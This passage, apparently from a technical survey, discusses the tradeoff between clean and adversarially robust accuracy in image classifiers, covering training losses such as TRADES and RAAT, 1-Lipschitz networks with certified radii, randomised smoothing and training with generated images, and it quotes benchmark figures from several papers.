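where x̃ is the helper, ỹ is its wrong label and γ is a weight. The wrong labels can also do harm. A cat at 0 would produce a helper at 0.2, where there are real cats, so γ has to be small enough for the real images to outweigh the helpers.

*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares HAT with TRADES and adversarial training on CIFAR-100, using a small network, ResNet-18. HAT had 59.2% clean accuracy and 23.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 55.4% and 24.5% for TRADES and 56.6% and 25.0% for adversarial training. HAT gained a few points of clean accuracy but lost about one point of robust accuracy, so it may only be at a different point on the same tradeoff. The comparison is imperfect because HAT's figures come from another paper, while the other results come from *Robust Alignment*'s own runs.

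*Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) reports the same excess and uses a teacher model to moderate it, but attributes only part of the tradeoff to it. If the explanation is right, making a network smoother everywhere could worsen the tradeoff. The network should be flat inside the perturbation ball but free to change quickly outside it.

### A different definition of robust error

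Pang and colleagues argue in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) that the usual definition of robust error is itself a major cause of the tradeoff. Let p(x) be the true probabilities of the labels at an input x, f(x) the network's estimate of them, and D a measure of the difference between two distributions. The usual error is the average over x of

max over x′ in the ball of D(p(x), f(x′)).

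This compares the output at the perturbed input x′ with the true probabilities at the original input x. If the true probabilities change within the ball, a network that reproduces them exactly still has a positive error. Suppose the probability of "cat" is 90% at x and 70% at x′. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence as D, a network that gives exactly these probabilities has an error of about 0.12 at x′. Training to reduce this error therefore pushes the network's output away from the true probabilities.

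Their alternative, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), uses the true probabilities at the perturbed input:

max over x′ in the ball of D(p(x′), f(x′)).

Under SCORE, the true distribution has zero error, which removes the conflict between robustness and accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' example of alternating intervals, the Bayes classifier has 100% robust error under the usual definition but 0% under SCORE.

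Pang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a comparison after 500 training steps, in which SCORE kept the benefits of training on the worst case. They say such training extracts more information from a limited sample, and cite AdvProp's gains on ImageNet as a larger example of the same effect.

How much SCORE can explain depends on how quickly the true probabilities change. If D is a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, the two errors at x differ by at most the largest change in p within the ball. If the classes are separated and the labels are certain, the correct label need not change within the ball, in which case the definitions agree. Changing each colour value in a photograph by 8 levels rarely makes a cat look less like a cat, so the difference should usually be small for photographs.

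SCORE also requires true probabilities for perturbed images. A training set has only one label for each original image, so any practical version has to approximate those probabilities. Redefining error does not change a benchmark result by itself, because benchmarks still compare a network's answer with the original image's label.

### Conflicts between clean and robust training

TRADES penalises the difference between a network's outputs on clean and perturbed images, and reducing this difference can harm clean accuracy. If a network gives "cat" a probability of 90% on a clean image and 40% on the perturbed one, training can narrow the difference by raising the 40% or by lowering the 90%. Some forms of invariance regularisation, the general name for such penalties, treat the clean output as a fixed target, so the penalty acts only through the perturbed output. This reduces the conflict between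 robustness and clean accuracy but does not remove it, because both outputs depend on the same weights.

Wang, Ye and colleagues examined images near the decision boundary as a source of the conflict between robustness and clean accuracy. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and identified the correctly classified training images on which an attack could fool the network with a radius of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual size. Shrinking the training perturbation on these images to 0.8/255, or to zero, barely affected robustness, and a suitable small perturbation improved clean accuracy. Shrinking it on the other images greatly reduced robustness. If few images are this close to the boundary, that could explain why robustness barely changed, but not why clean accuracy improved.

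Their method, Robust Alignment Adversarial Training (RAAT), makes two changes:

1. It trains on perturbations of a tenth of the usual size for images near the boundary, and full-sized perturbations for the rest.
2. It makes two randomly altered copies of each image, for example by cropping or flipping, attacks both and blends the attacked copies. A penalty then compares the output on this blend with a blend of the outputs on the unattacked copies.

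With u and v as the copies, u′ and v′ as their attacked versions and b as a random blending weight, the loss is

loss(f(x′), y) + λ · JS( f(b·u′ + (1 − b)·v′), b·f(u) + (1 − b)·f(v) ).

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The penalty applies only to images the network classifies correctly, and λ = 1.

In principle, this goal differs from local Lipschitzness. The network's internal representation of an image may change under attack, as long as it changes in proportion to the perturbation and the label stays the same. Wang, Ye and colleagues prove that, for vanishingly small perturbations, the penalty acts on the second and higher derivatives of the output, which measure how the output bends, and not on the first derivative, which determines the local Lipschitz constant. But at the perturbation sizes used in training, the penalty can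 also favour smoothness. If the two copies were identical, it would compare the outputs on a perturbed and a clean image, much as TRADES does.

The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, averaged over three runs. Cons-AT is an earlier method that encourages a network to give the same output on two attacked copies of an image. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs.

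| Dataset and network | Adversarial training | TRADES | Cons-AT | RAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.9% / 46.7% | 79.7% / 47.6% | 83.4% / 47.7% | 83.7% / 47.9% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.5% / 51.0% | 85.4% / 51.9% | 86.9% / 50.8% | 87.5% / 51.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.6% / 25.0% | 55.4% / 24.5% | 58.5% / 25.4% | 58.5% / 25.7% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 60.0% / 27.3% | 59.5% / 27.7% | 60.8% / 27.7% | 59.9% / 27.8% |
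| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 46.3% / 17.1% | 46.8% / 16.6% | 46.5% / 17.6% | 46.8% / 17.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet-28-10 | 47.8% / 20.0% | 51.1% / 20.0% | 50.1% / 20.6% | 49.3% / 21.3% |

RAAT had higher clean accuracy and higher accuracy under AutoAttack than adversarial training in five of the six rows, by at most 2.0 and 1.3 points respectively. On CIFAR-10 with the larger network, clean accuracy rose by only 0.05 points. Raghunathan and colleagues got 95.2% from ordinary training of that architecture, so RAAT closed almost none of the gap of nearly eight points between ordinary and adversarial training.

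Another recent explanation concerns images that are hard to learn. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often networks misclassified them during training. In adversarial training, accuracy under attack on the 10,000 hardest images began to rise when the learning rate fell after 100 passes through the training data. Robust overfitting began at the same point, which suggests that the network was memorising those images.

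Removing hard images at that stage raised test accuracy under attack. It also raised the clean accuracy of ordinarily trained networks, though by less. This seems to conflict with Sanyal and colleagues' view that learning unusual images helps clean accuracy. Both could be right if the very hardest images are mostly mislabelled or unrepresentative, as Lee and colleagues suggest. Their method keeps the hard images but gives harder images less certain training labels.

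Adversarial training might also overwrite weights that a pretrained network needs for clean images. Wang, Ding and Wang therefore update only about 5% of the weights, choosing those with the largest gradients during a preliminary pass of adversarial training. They compared their method with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, a small vision transformer was 3.5 points more accurate under AutoAttack with their method than with LoRA. A larger one had 3.0 points more clean accuracy than with LoRA and was more robust than when all its weights were trained adversarially.

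The selected weights are called critical for robustness, and setting the top 5% to zero in an adversarially trained network cut its accuracy under PGD from 43.6% to 3.7%. Clean accuracy also fell, from 85.0% to 29.8%, so the same weights matter a great deal for ordinary classification, and clean and robust accuracy do not seem to depend on fully separate parts of the network.

### Training for smoothness

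Nayal, Mousatat and Rasheed (2025), in *Adversarial robustness through Lipschitz-Guided Stochastic Depth in Neural Networks*, tried to make a small vision transformer smoother by randomly skipping layers during training. A skipped layer passes its input on unchanged, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. They set the probability of skipping layer l out of L to

1 − κ^(l/L), with κ = 0.7,

so that training skips later layers more often. On CIFAR-10, the network had 90.9% clean accuracy and 31.1% under AutoAttack, compared with 91.0% and 28.5% without skipping. A standard schedule, with skipping rates that rise in a straight line to 10%, gave 89.3% and 24.1%.

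Accuracy under attack rose, but the measured local Lipschitz constant did not fall. Its mean was 0.0119 with the new schedule and 0.0111 without skipping, and the new schedule also had a slightly higher median and maximum. Nayal and colleagues measured it using input changes with an ℓ2 length of 1/255, and do not describe searching for the worst one. The measurements therefore do not support the idea that smoothness caused the improvement.

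Other details make the improvement itself doubtful:

- The attack radius is 8/255, but Nayal and colleagues do not state the norm or describe any adversarial training. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have almost no accuracy under ℓ∞ attack at that radius, so 28.5% for the baseline is surprising.
- Their derivation mixes up the probabilities of skipping and keeping a layer. The resulting bound on the Lipschitz constant rises with more skipping, when it should fall.
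- Their formula gives a 30% chance of skipping the last layer, but they put it at about 10%.
- They report a 75% reduction in computation per forward pass, although the formula skips only about 17% of layers on average.

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) reports a better-controlled test. A network φ turns each image into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and a separate classifier labels the embedding. If φ changes embeddings by at most L times the change in the image, and the label stays the same for embedding changes up to size r, then it also stays the same for image changes up to size r/L. This is another form of the rule relating margins to Lipschitz constants.

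To keep L small, they add random Gaussian noise n to each training image and penalise any embedding change that exceeds the target:

max(0, ‖φ(x + n) − φ(x)‖² − L²‖n‖²).

The paper trains the same small networks with and without this penalty and compares three classifiers: an ordinary linear layer, a support vector machine and a prototype classifier. The last stores one learned example image per class and picks the class whose example has the nearest embedding. The table gives clean accuracy without the penalty, then with it. Imagenette is an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet.

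| Dataset | Linear layer | Support vector machine | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.2% → 98.4% | 98.3% → 98.5% | 97.8% → 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.0% → 76.3% | 78.8% → 76.8% | 79.2% → 76.5% |
| Imagenette | 73.2% → 65.2% | 78.1% → 68.4% | 76.4% → 67.2% |

The penalty slightly raised clean accuracy on MNIST but lowered it by 2 to 10 points on photographs. As the penalty's weight rose from 1 to 100 on CIFAR-10, the average ratio of embedding change to image change fell from 0.200 to 0.034, and clean accuracy fell from 78.1% to 67.0%. On MNIST, the same increase lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4 points. All the networks trained for 50 passes over the training data. Khan and colleagues attribute the large drop in accuracy on Imagenette to slower convergence under the penalty, so longer training might recover some of it.

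The effect on robustness is less clear. On MNIST, the prototype classifier with the penalty kept about 53% accuracy against 40 steps of PGD at a radius of 0.2, while every network without the penalty had almost none. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 change needed to fool the prototype classifier was 0.194 with or without the penalty. Khan and colleagues write in one place that the penalty clearly helped the two other classifiers on CIFAR-10 at small radii, and in another that it did not. Their CIFAR-10 tests used 20 steps of PGD from one random start and no AutoAttack, so accuracy under attack could be lower than they report.

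The penalty is also measured along random directions rather than the worst-case direction an adversary looks for. For a linear function of 3,072 values, a random change typically moves the output only 1/55 as far as the worst change of the same length. A network can therefore have a low penalty on most random changes and still be very sensitive to an attack. The penalty may also shrink all the embeddings together, reducing the margins along with the Lipschitz constant. The experiment isolates this penalty's effect on clean accuracy, but not the effect of a better ratio of margin to worst-case Lipschitz constant.

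### Combining an accurate network and a robust one

Combining the outputs of an ordinary network g and a robust network h can give a better pair of accuracies than adversarial training alone. The simplest mixture averages their probabilities:

(1 − α) · g(x) + α · h(x).

Suppose an image shows a cat, but h gives "dog" 45% and "cat" 35%, while g gives "cat" 99% and "dog" 1%. With α = 0.6, the mixture gives "cat" about 61% and "dog" about 27%, so g corrects the error. Under attack, an adversary might make g certain of the wrong class. The mixture still gives the right answer if h's probability for the correct class exceeds every other by more than

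(1 − α) / α,

which is about 0.67 for α = 0.6. Mixing therefore works well if h is confident on the images it classifies correctly under attack and unsure about the clean images it gets wrong. Adaptive smoothing, a method by Bai and colleagues, varies α from one input to another instead of using a fixed value.

Such hybrids can come close to the clean accuracy of ordinary networks. MixedNUTS, which has the highest clean accuracy among Bunzel's robust CIFAR-10 models, reaches about 95.2%, roughly the same as the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 that Raghunathan and colleagues trained. Testing a mixture requires care because very confident outputs from g can leave an attack with no useful gradients.

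Two networks and an averaging step still form a single classifier, and one larger network could contain both. A successful mixture is therefore evidence against the claim that robust classifiers must lose as much clean accuracy as adversarially trained ones do. It does not show how to train one network to learn features that are both accurate and robust. The guarantee also excludes images that h misclassifies under attack, so mixing can recover clean accuracy but offers no clear way to bring robust accuracy close to 100%.

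### How large the gains are

For a fixed architecture and training set, the new losses have improved results only slightly under strong attacks. Wang, Ye and colleagues also added their two changes to ReBAT, an existing method with high robust accuracy, using a network similar to ResNet-18. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 82.1% to 82.8%, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 50.7% to 51.7%. On the same architecture, averaging the weights over the course of adversarial training, without treating boundary images differently, gave 83.5% clean accuracy and 49.9% under AutoAttack.

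Gains in robust accuracy can look larger under weaker attacks. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, RAAT was 2.7 points more accurate than standard adversarial training under ten-step PGD, but only 1.2 points more accurate under AutoAttack, the stronger attack. A variant, RAAT++, was more accurate than RAAT under PGD but slightly less accurate under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy was 4 points lower.

Figures from different papers are even harder to compare. Wang, Ye and colleagues list two sets of CIFAR-100 results for MAIL, a method that gives more weight to images near the decision boundary. In one comparison, MAIL has 60.7% clean accuracy and 22.4% accuracy under AutoAttack. In another, which uses a closely related network, it has 46.5% and 16.7%. These differences are far larger than most improvements that researchers claim for new methods.

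None of these experiments shows that greater local Lipschitzness recovers clean accuracy. HAT discourages unnecessary smoothness outside the ball, RAAT changes both the perturbations and the loss, and Khan and colleagues' smoothness penalty lowered clean accuracy on photographs. A stricter test would use networks whose design guarantees a Lipschitz bound, because a training penalty only encourages one.

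## Networks with a Lipschitz bound built in

Some researchers build networks whose Lipschitz constant cannot exceed a chosen value, usually 1, regardless of training. The bound makes it possible to certify these networks' predictions, and their clean accuracy shows more directly how much guaranteeing smoothness lowers accuracy.

### Layers that never stretch a change

If no layer of a network can increase the distance between two inputs, the whole network can't either. Such a network is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that the distance between its score vectors for two images is at most the distance between the images. Most work of this kind measures both distances in the ℓ2 norm.

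ReLU units already have a Lipschitz constant of 1. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and its Lipschitz constant is W's spectral norm, the largest factor by which W stretches any input. Dividing W by its spectral norm brings the constant down to 1, but it also scales down the layer's output for every other input by the same factor. If W triples one input value and halves another, dividing by 3 leaves the first unchanged and cuts the second to a sixth. After several such layers, almost nothing of the second value remains.

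Many designs therefore use orthogonal matrices, which preserve all lengths, as rotations do. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe three ways to obtain them:

- A penalty in the loss pulls W towards an orthogonal matrix. In practice this gets close but gives no strict bound.
- A formula computes W from unconstrained numbers and can only produce a valid matrix. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal for every square matrix θ, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust θ freely.
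- The optimiser starts from an orthogonal W and moves only along the set of orthogonal matrices.

### From the margin to a certified radius

Suppose an adversary changes an image by an ℓ2 distance d. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the list of scores then also moves by at most d. The margin shrinks most if the correct score falls and the highest rival rises by the same amount while all other scores stay put. Each of the two can move by d/√2, because (d/√2)² + (d/√2)² = d². The margin m therefore falls by at most 2d/√2 = √2·d, and the label cannot change as long as

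d < m/√2.

The earlier rule, m/(2L), gives a smaller radius for L = 1 because it lets both scores move by the full distance d.

For example, if the scores are 1.2 for "cat", 0.7 for "dog" and 0.1 for "ship", the margin is 0.5 and the certified radius is 0.5/√2, or about 0.354. Researchers usually report results at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, which are about 0.141, 0.282 and 0.424. This prediction is certified at the first two radii but not the third. The calculation requires only one pass through the network, without running an attack.

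Brau and colleagues compared an ordinary network with a 1-Lipschitz one on the same CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network, a ResNet-56, had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24.

### Why multiplying layer bounds overestimates

For an ordinary trained network, the product of the layers' spectral norms is usually too large to certify anything useful, because it assumes that every layer stretches a change in the input by that layer's largest factor. Suppose one layer multiplies the first input value by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. The product of their norms is 100, although together they leave every input unchanged. Orthogonal layers avoid this problem because they preserve the length of a change in any direction.

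ReLU units are a second reason that the product of layer bounds overestimates a network's Lipschitz constant. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) uses the absolute value |x| as an example. A network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and its layer bounds multiply to 2, although |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The product is too large because it allows for both units being active at once, which never happens.

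A local bound can remove such overestimates. Within a distance of 1 from x = 3, the second unit is always off, so dropping it from the calculation gives the correct constant of 1. In a larger network, one can leave out of the layer norms any units found to stay off throughout the ball around an image. Huang and colleagues trained certifiably robust networks with local bounds in 2021.

The drawback is that each image needs its own calculation. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) gives a global bound that is provably better than the simple product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. It still describes global constants as conservative, and leaves local constants that are quick to compute to future work.

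### What a 1-Lipschitz network can express

Huster and colleagues argued that bounding the product of the layer norms limits what a network can represent. They trained two-layer networks on MNIST with a penalty on this product. Increasing the penalty lowered clean accuracy, and beyond some point it no longer enlarged the certified radii. The certificates were about as weak on training images as on new ones, which suggests underfitting rather than poor generalisation.

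Their theorem limits how much a ReLU network's slope can vary along a straight line through the input space. If the layer norms, measured for ℓ∞ changes, multiply to k, then the sizes of all the slope changes plus the sizes of the slopes at the two ends total at most 2k. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and has size 1 at each end, so the total is 4 and k must be at least 2. A zigzag with nine bends and slopes of ±1 has a total of 20, so k must be at least 10, although the true Lipschitz constant is still 1. Certificates based on k would then be at most a tenth as large as the true constant allows. A classifier's score may have to zigzag like this if the classes alternate along a line.

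Better activation functions remove the limit. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation*, proposed GroupSort, which sorts the values within small groups of units instead of setting negative ones to zero. With groups of two, a network can compute |x| as follows:

1. Turn x into the pair (x/√2, −x/√2).
2. Sort the pair with the larger value first, which gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2).
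3. Subtract the second value from the first and divide by √2, which gives |x|.

Both linear steps have a spectral norm of 1 and sorting is 1-Lipschitz, so the product of the bounds is 1. If ReLU replaces sorting, linear steps of the same norm give only |x|/2 instead of |x|.

Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function. Brau and colleagues caution that the proof uses ℓ∞ norms and does not carry over directly to the ℓ2 certificates. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) extends this kind of result to residual networks, in which layers add their output to their input. According to Brau and colleagues, the question remains open for networks with several outputs, which classifiers with more than two classes need.

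Béthune and colleagues proved more generally that, for any two-class classifier whose two regions are closed sets, some 1-Lipschitz function has the same decision boundary. The 1-Lipschitz constraint therefore does not limit clean accuracy.

The Lipschitz constraint can still limit how large the certificates are, because rescaling an ordinary network's scores to make it 1-Lipschitz also shrinks its margins. Huster and colleagues studied how large the certificates can be, so the two results are compatible.

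### How the loss sets the balance

Béthune and colleagues blame the poor accuracy of many 1-Lipschitz networks partly on the loss. For two classes labelled −1 and +1, the usual loss with a temperature τ is

log(1 + e^(−τ · y · f(x))).

An ordinary network's scores can grow until this loss is arbitrarily small, but a 1-Lipschitz network's cannot. Suppose one image's score is on the correct side of the boundary by 0.25 and another's is on the wrong side by 0.05. At τ = 1 their losses are 0.58 and 0.72, so correcting the second image reduces the loss only slightly. At τ = 100 the losses are almost 0 and about 5, so training concentrates on the misclassified image.

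At a very low τ, training favours a large average margin even if that causes errors. Béthune and colleagues proved that, in this limit, the error can approach 50% even when the classes do not overlap. A high τ gives accuracy similar to an ordinary network's but small certificates. With a suitable setting, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Prach and Lampert also found that a single architecture could reach high clean accuracy or high certified accuracy, depending on the loss.

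Brau and colleagues use the opposite definition of temperature, dividing the scores by it. With this definition, a higher temperature raises certified accuracy at large radii and lowers clean accuracy.

The GloRo networks of Leino and colleagues are trained for a particular radius ε. They add a "not certified" class whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2·L·ε. The predicted class outscores this extra class exactly when the prediction is certified at ε. In the cat example, the extra class scores about 0.9 at 36/255, below the cat's 1.2, but about 1.3 at 108/255. Ordinary training with this extra class therefore rewards predictions that are both correct and certified.

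### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) achieve the highest certified accuracies at these ℓ2 radii in *LipNeXt*. They update the network's matrices along the set of orthogonal matrices and correct accumulated errors once per pass through the training data.

LipNeXt also replaces convolutions, the layers that usually combine neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image and possibly reverses its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its internal features by one position and mixes them with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

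The table compares LipNeXt with AOL (2022), LiResNet (2023) and BRONet (2025). Hu introduced LiResNet with other colleagues. All radii are ℓ2. The generated images come from a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
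| LiResNet | 83 million | no | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

These figures are not comparable with robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, which allows changes with an ℓ2 length more than 12 times 36/255.

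The best LipNeXt network, trained with extra images, is 2.5 points less accurate on clean images than the WideResNet-28-10 that Raghunathan and colleagues trained in the ordinary way. Without the extra images, the gap is about 10 points. Networks with a guaranteed Lipschitz bound can therefore be quite accurate, but they still lose some clean accuracy, even when the certificates cover only small changes.

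The table also shows a tradeoff between clean and certified accuracy among the certified networks. AOL's clean accuracy is 13.4 points lower than that of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt, but its certified accuracy at radius 108/255 is 5.7 points higher. Enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters without extra images raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii.

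Certified accuracy is also well below the best accuracy measured under attack. The leading RobustBench model for ℓ2 changes has 87.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at a radius of 0.5, while LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 55.8% at the smaller radius of 0.424. The gap may come from differences between the networks, adversarial examples that the attacks miss, and certificates that underestimate the safe distance. We can't tell from these figures how much each contributes.

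The classes are far enough apart to allow larger certificates. Huster and colleagues report that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at an ℓ2 distance of at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class. A function built from distances to stored images, much like that of Yang and colleagues, could certify those images at radii up to 2.29, though it would probably generalise poorly.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

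The drop in test accuracy is larger on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius. Each table cell gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy. LiResNet++ is the 2024 version of LiResNet.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | ℓ2 radius 36/255 | ℓ2 radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| LiResNet++ | 83 million | yes | 49.0% / 38.3% | – |
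| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% / 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

The largest LipNeXt is almost 20 points less accurate on clean images than the ordinary ResNet-50 that Xie and colleagues trained. The same architecture loses another 16 points when the target radius is 1 instead of 36/255.

Some of this loss comes from limited capacity. When Hu and colleagues made a 32-layer LipNeXt four times as wide, its clean accuracy on a subset of 400 ImageNet classes rose from 40.5% to 51.7%, and its certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Since both rose, the Lipschitz bound does not force a fixed tradeoff between them.

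### When a certificate is wrong

These certificates assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) reports cases in which rounding errors invalidate certificates from a formally verified program. It describes a certifier that accounts for rounding and loses little certified accuracy on most datasets but more on CIFAR-10. Brau and colleagues note that LipNeXt trains in reduced precision, so its bound depends on the arithmetic of the whole system.

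The power method, the usual way to estimate a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the certified radius too large. If 32 layers each have a true norm of 1.02 but the program treats each norm as 1, the real bound could be 1.88, and the reported radius would be almost twice what the proof supports. Brau and colleagues also describe an exploit against the reference implementation of GloRo. The implementation certified a model on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on more images than the certificate allowed.

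### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify an ordinary network without constraining its layers. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a vote. If the top two classes have vote shares p₁ and p₂, the certified ℓ2 radius is (σ/2) · (Ψ⁻¹(p₁) − Ψ⁻¹(p₂)), where Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. With shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is about 1.28σ, which is 0.32 for σ = 0.25 and 1.28 for σ = 1. Stronger noise can therefore certify a larger radius, but it also hides more of the image, so the network misclassifies more clean images and its votes become less decisive. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks smoothing alongside Lipschitz networks as the best current approaches for ℓ2 changes. Hu and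 colleagues object that smoothing needs thousands of passes per image and can wrongly certify a prediction, usually with a probability below 0.1%.

### Transformers with enforced bounds

Standard transformers have no global Lipschitz constant. Their attention layers compute how much each part of the input affects the others by multiplying two functions of the input. The result can change ever faster as the input grows, just as x² does.

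In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) bounded a transformer's Lipschitz constant by scaling down the attention scores, removing layer normalisation and capping the norm of every weight matrix after each training step. They also made each residual connection a weighted average of a block's input and output, because adding the two can double the size of a change in the input, even when the block is 1-Lipschitz.

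The language models have 145 million parameters and were trained on internet text. Their accuracy is how often they correctly predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Their Lipschitz bounds use a root-mean-square norm, so they are not comparable with those of the image classifiers.

| Lipschitz bound | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 21.2% |
| 10^110 | 36.5% |
| 10^264 | 39.5% |
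| none (ordinary baseline) | 39.4% |

A bound of 10 reduced accuracy by almost half. The network that matched the baseline also trained on four times as much text, and its bound is far too large to certify anything. Its true Lipschitz constant may be much smaller, because the bound multiplies the worst cases of all the layers. On one batch of text, that network's largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline.

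Small bounds reduced accuracy less on easier tasks. A transformer with about 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text, with a lower loss than a published baseline that may not have been carefully tuned. Newhouse and colleagues also trained two simple fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, one with a bound of 15.2 and one with 7,618.8. Both had about 45% clean accuracy, far below that of current image classifiers, but the network with the smaller bound kept more of its accuracy under strong ℓ2 attacks. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with robustness certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

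## Experiments with more data, larger models and human judges

Extra training images have recovered more clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 than any new training loss. Between 2020 and 2023, extra images and longer training raised the clean accuracy of robust WideResNet-70-16 networks from 85.3% to 93.3%, and their accuracy under attack from 57.1% to 70.7%.

### From unlabelled photographs to generated images

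The first large gain came from robust self-training on images that an ordinary network had labelled. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) used 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. They also found that extra images mattered much more than their labels. When they removed the labels from SVHN's 531,000 extra images and had a network guess them, adding these images still raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points. Restoring the true labels added at most one more point.

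Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, used no outside images at all. Their method has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier and a diffusion model, which turns random noise into images, on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.
2. Generate up to 100 million new images and label them with the classifier, which is 95.7% accurate.
3. Train a robust network on a mixture of original and generated images.

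*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* describes almost the same procedure with a newer diffusion model that can produce images of a requested class. The table compares the results at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The last three rows use WideResNet-70-16.

| Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None (TRADES) | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| 500,000 photographs (Carmon and colleagues) | 89.7% | 62.5% |
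| None (WideResNet-70-16) | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 100 million generated images (Gowal and colleagues) | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 50 million generated images (*Better Diffusion Models*) | 93.3% | 70.7% |

The first two rows use attacks that predate AutoAttack, so their accuracy under attack is probably too high relative to the others.

Better images mainly raised clean accuracy. With a WideResNet-28-10, one million images from the newer generator and 100 million from the older one both gave about 63.4% robust accuracy, but clean accuracy was 91.1% with the newer images and 87.5% with the older ones. Some of this gain may come from filtering, because the million images were the 20% that an ordinary classifier scored highest. A larger network mainly raised robust accuracy. With 50 million images, moving from WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16 added 3.5 points of robust accuracy and 1.0 point of clean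 accuracy.

The best WideResNet-28-10 in *Better Diffusion Models* has 92.4% clean accuracy, 2.8 points below the ordinary network of Raghunathan and colleagues, which trained without extra images. When the robust and ordinary networks both trained with the photographs that Carmon and colleagues collected, the ordinary one was 6.7 points more accurate. Generated images may help ordinary networks less than photographs do, and Gowal and colleagues describe a widespread belief that generated images do not help them at all.

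### Information left in the original photographs

A generator trained only on CIFAR-10 gets all its information from those 50,000 photographs, apart from general assumptions about images built into its design. If its output improves a robust network, then adversarial training on the photographs alone left useful information unused. This supports the claim by Yang and colleagues that training methods are partly to blame. It also means a large drop from training to test accuracy under attack does not prove that the training set is too small.

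Even very poor generated images improved robustness slightly. Gowal and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian distribution to the photographs of each class and drew a million blurry images from them. Robust accuracy rose by 0.9 points when these images made up a fifth of each batch. Across ten repeated runs without them, the standard deviation was 0.4 points.

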